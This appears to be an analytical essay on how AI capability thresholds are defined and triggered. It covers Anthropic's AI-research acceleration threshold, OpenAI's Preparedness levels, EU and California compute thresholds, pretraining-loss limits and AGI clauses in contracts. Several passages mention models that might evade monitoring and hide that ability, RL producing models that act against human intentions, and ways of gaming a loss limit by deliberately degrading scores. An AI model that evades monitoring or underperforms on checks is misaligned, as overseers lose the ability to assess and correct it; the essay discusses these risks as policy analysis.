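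The rewrite also weakened the consequences. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic justified this change by the risk that less careful competitors would overtake it, so saturated tests don't explain the change.

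For AI research, Anthropic adopted a threshold that depends on how fast models improve. Anthropic (2026) reworded it in April because readers had found it unclear, and the company revised it again in July. Anthropic can now cross it in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or there could be "dramatic acceleration", which requires all of the following:

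- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations without such help.
- Automated research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubled progress means one year brings as much improvement as two did before. In Anthropic's example, a normal year of better software and more computing power has the same effect as multiplying compute by 9. A year of doubled progress would then have the same effect as multiplying compute by 81 (9 × 9).

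Unlike an exam, this threshold can't saturate, but progress is still hard to measure because there is no consistent unit, the y-axis problem described in *General capability* (Lewis, 2026). The problem remains even when comparing years instead of points, because Anthropic still has to estimate where two years at the old pace would have led, and that estimate depends on the scale.

The measurement is also too imprecise for a threshold of exactly 2. With a margin as wide as METR's (1.5 to 2.8 around an estimate of 1.9), a company that waited until the whole interval was above 2 would act at an estimate of about 2.7, while one that acted as soon as it couldn't rule out a doubling would act at about 1.5. When the duties begin therefore depends largely on which side has to prove its case.

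The July revision settled one dispute in favour of acting later. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI keeps it at the old pace, then AI has doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the slowdown and AI's help might continue to cancel out, leaving no particular reason to expect an explosion. That is sensible for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but AI might be doing most of the research in such a case, which makes human oversight harder even at a constant pace. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

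### How the threshold came to be crossed

METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold, but agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from them were low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet" on whether the threshold had been crossed. After METR assessed the following months, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had crossed it.

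Anthropic announced its own decision in documents for investors. On 2 November, its amended prospectus said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. A week later, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said the model did not meet it, though the company was uncertain. The next day, another amendment to the prospectus said Anthropic had met the threshold. Zinner explains that the last two statements are compatible because the system card concerns one model, while the filing relies on Anthropic's expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

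Acting on expectations makes sense because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the company has done the research and trained the models, which may be too late for safeguards that take months to build. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a score. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and Anthropic had METR leave out its forecasts for future models.

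Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans include ambitious research on security, keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for threats. If it leaves important information out of a public risk report on such models, an outside reviewer must see the full version. Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, in which case it would wait until it can make a strong case for safety. It separately promises to match competitors' safety measures if every competitor can make such a case.

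A company that must shut down its main business when an uncertain estimate passes 2 has a strong incentive to find that the estimate is 1.9. It has less reason to resist a finding that leads only to more logging and outside review, but such a finding may do little to change how fast the company builds stronger models.

OpenAI set a much higher bar than Anthropic, which requires a doubling in speed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined a "critical" level of AI self-improvement, which a model could reach by being a superhuman research scientist. The threshold would also be met if a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, took a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and OpenAI could sustain that pace for several months. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic includes a twofold speed-up but is well below a fivefold one, so the same evidence could trigger Anthropic's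 rule without coming close to triggering OpenAI's. A fivefold speed-up is much easier to recognise, but it leaves less time to respond.

OpenAI also had a lower level, "high", for models as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Isolated programming tasks can't establish whether a model reaches that level, because the level depends on how much more the researchers get done. OpenAI would need something like an uplift trial on its own staff.

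### What the law counts

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These models have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can use benchmarks to decide whether a model qualifies. The Act also presumes that a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer then has to notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

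The Commission can also designate models below that line. It considers their size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. Developers of designated models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The EU's definition compares a model with the best ones, so it becomes too broad when tests saturate. If the best model scores 98% on a saturated test, a much weaker model that scores 97% seems to match it. To avoid the extra duties, the weaker model's developer would need a harder test on which its model does clearly worse. Developers usually want high scores, but this one would gain from a low score and have little reason to help its model do well.

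California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses training compute rather than benchmark scores to decide which models it covers. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its developer must publish a report when it releases the model and must report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The companies choose the tests. If those tests saturate, a company can still comply by describing a method that can no longer rule out such a risk.

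### Training compute as a substitute

Lawmakers had good reasons to choose compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) argues that compute corresponds to performance, apart from occasional surprising leaps, and so can identify the models that need closer evaluation. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, whereas capability tests can only be run once a model exists. And a model can't lower its compute total by deliberately underperforming on tests.

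The link between training compute and capability has since weakened. According to Kaplan, Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 53 does not define those as frontier models. The law still applies to Anthropic if it has trained any model above the threshold, but Anthropic would not have to publish the report required for each new frontier model when it releases a smaller one. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ may still cover many of these models.

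Better software makes any fixed compute threshold less useful over time. If efficiency triples every year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations to train would need only 10²⁵ for the same capability after about 2.1 years. Compute then has the same problem as a saturated benchmark, because a low number no longer rules out a dangerous model.

It has also become less clear which compute to count. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining used to account for 90–99% of training compute. Developers now also use large models to write training data for smaller ones, or train a small model to imitate a large one. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10²⁶ operations on a model it never releases and 10²⁵ on a smaller one that learns from it. If the law counts only the second step, it records about a fiftieth of the compute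 used. The EU Act's recitals count generating synthetic data, but someone still has to decide how much of the large model's own training to include.

Simply lowering the threshold would cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. It also predicted that a moving threshold, set to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year. But if the largest run used 10²⁷ operations, this threshold would be 10²⁶, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models would again fall below it.

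Regulators also have to rely on what companies tell them about training compute, since Kaplan says public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. Compute would work better as one of several criteria for identifying companies that need oversight, alongside revenue and total spending on AI research. Those companies would then have to test all their strongest models, whatever each cost to train. This would still miss a small company that copies a frontier model cheaply, so regulators would also need the power to designate a model because of what it can do.

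### A limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki of OpenAI wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports the idea. Mowshowitz reports that Altman connects it with the White House Accords, in which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards.

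Such a limit wouldn't require anyone to guess which dangerous ability will appear next. But 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) lists three objections from Kaplan, including that loss doesn't measure what models learn in reinforcement learning. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, at 0.876, but allowed the more capable o3, at 0.902.

Kaplan also thinks that companies could evade the limit with almost no effort by making the loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It would give every word with a Z a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite, though it could still be extremely capable.

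That trick is obvious, but a subtler version is possible. If a model gives a word one tenth of the probability it should, the loss on that word rises by ln 10, or about 2.3. Doing this to 2.6% of words would raise the average loss by about 0.06. A model with a true loss of 0.70, the level at which Pachocki expects transformative new abilities, would then score 0.76, about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. To catch this, Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities appear.

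The objection that should most worry safety researchers is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning riskier than pretraining because it may be more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A limit could therefore slow pretraining, which is easier to measure, and speed up a kind of training that is harder to control.

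*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies could also keep improving their methods while they wait. If software efficiency triples every year, a company that resumes after 18 months has methods about five times as efficient as before and could quickly make up much of the lost progress. Larsen and colleagues add that existing pretrained models may already be good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone.

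They still support the limit if a reasonable third party enforces it. Even a temporary delay could give safety researchers more time, and companies could later extend the agreement to other kinds of training. This is a fair defence of the limit as a first step, but it depends on companies using the time for safety and on the agreement lasting long enough for them to improve it.

Kaplan would also track how capable models are once fully trained, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about, but they are harder to measure. Capability indices depend on tests that are saturating, a model that can evade monitoring may hide that ability, and METR could only roughly estimate the speed-up at Anthropic, even with access to the company's data. Loss is more precise but less relevant, so it makes more sense as a backup limit than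 as the only one.

Governments could also limit the inputs to AI research instead of its outputs. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes restricting the compute that companies spend on improving AI capabilities. This doesn't require a capability test, but inspectors need rules for classifying each kind of work. The proposal counts some harmless work as capabilities research because companies would otherwise relabel their projects to avoid the limit.

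### Contracts that depend on AGI

A finding that AGI exists can also have legal consequences. The best-known example is OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early investor. Under the original terms, OpenAI's board could decide that the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft would then have no rights to that technology. The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had also agreed to define AGI as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit, a condition that no benchmark could have tested.

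In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, while Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier. This made a false or self-serving declaration less likely, but the panel would still have had to choose among definitions of AGI that give different answers for the same model.

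In April 2026 the companies changed the agreement again, and OpenAI's payments now run until 2030 whatever progress its technology makes. So the payments didn't end when Greg Brockman said in September that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. The two companies with the most money at stake chose a fixed date over a disputed finding that AGI had been reached, which is a good model for other contracts. If a contract has to depend on capability, the parties can name a measurable event, such as an AI completing certain work at a certain price, and say who will check it.

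OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter says this might apply if the project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Several forecasters now give probabilities close to that, but they disagree about what would count as success, and the charter doesn't say who would decide.

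### What each claim would justify

People treat three different claims as one when they cite a saturated test as a reason for a pause, or when they dismiss a pause because the test was flawed. The table shows what each claim would support if true.

| Claim | What it would justify | What it would not justify by itself | Evidence to seek first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark no longer informs us about a stated question | Replacing the test, and adding cheap safeguards if it was the main evidence that a model was harmless | Concluding that the model is dangerous, or stopping all AI development | Results on harder tasks, and trials with people |
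| A system is an AGI | Testing it for many kinds of harm, and preparing for broad changes in work | Choosing a particular safeguard, since the label doesn't identify a particular danger | Results on a representative sample of real work |
| AI progress is feeding on itself | Outside access to AI companies, stronger security, more frequent reviews and possibly limits on the pace of research | Concluding that the models already on sale are dangerous | Company records of software efficiency and of how much research AI does |

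Each claim calls for a different kind of rule. Rules about individual models can't control an explosion, because a company could speed up its research for months without releasing anything. Slowing research wouldn't make a model that is already on sale safer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic now treats the speed of research as a separate policy question.

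Disclosure would help with all three claims, but it may not be enough. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports state laws that make developers publish their safety practices, but argues that governments now need to play a larger role. It proposes requiring developers of the most capable models to test for serious risks, hire independent evaluators and disclose incidents. It also calls on governments to invest in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from.

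Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more weight on that last kind of measure. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that people and organisations will determine the pace of AI's effects more than the technology's capabilities will. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

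Resilience doesn't depend on detecting a threshold. A hospital that can restore its systems after an attack is safer whether the attacker used an AGI, an ordinary model or no AI at all. Governments can start building resilience while experts still disagree about what the tests mean. But a hospital may need years to replace old software, and a large country has thousands of hospitals. If AI research is accelerating as fast as some forecasters believe, much of this work would come too late unless something also slowed the research.
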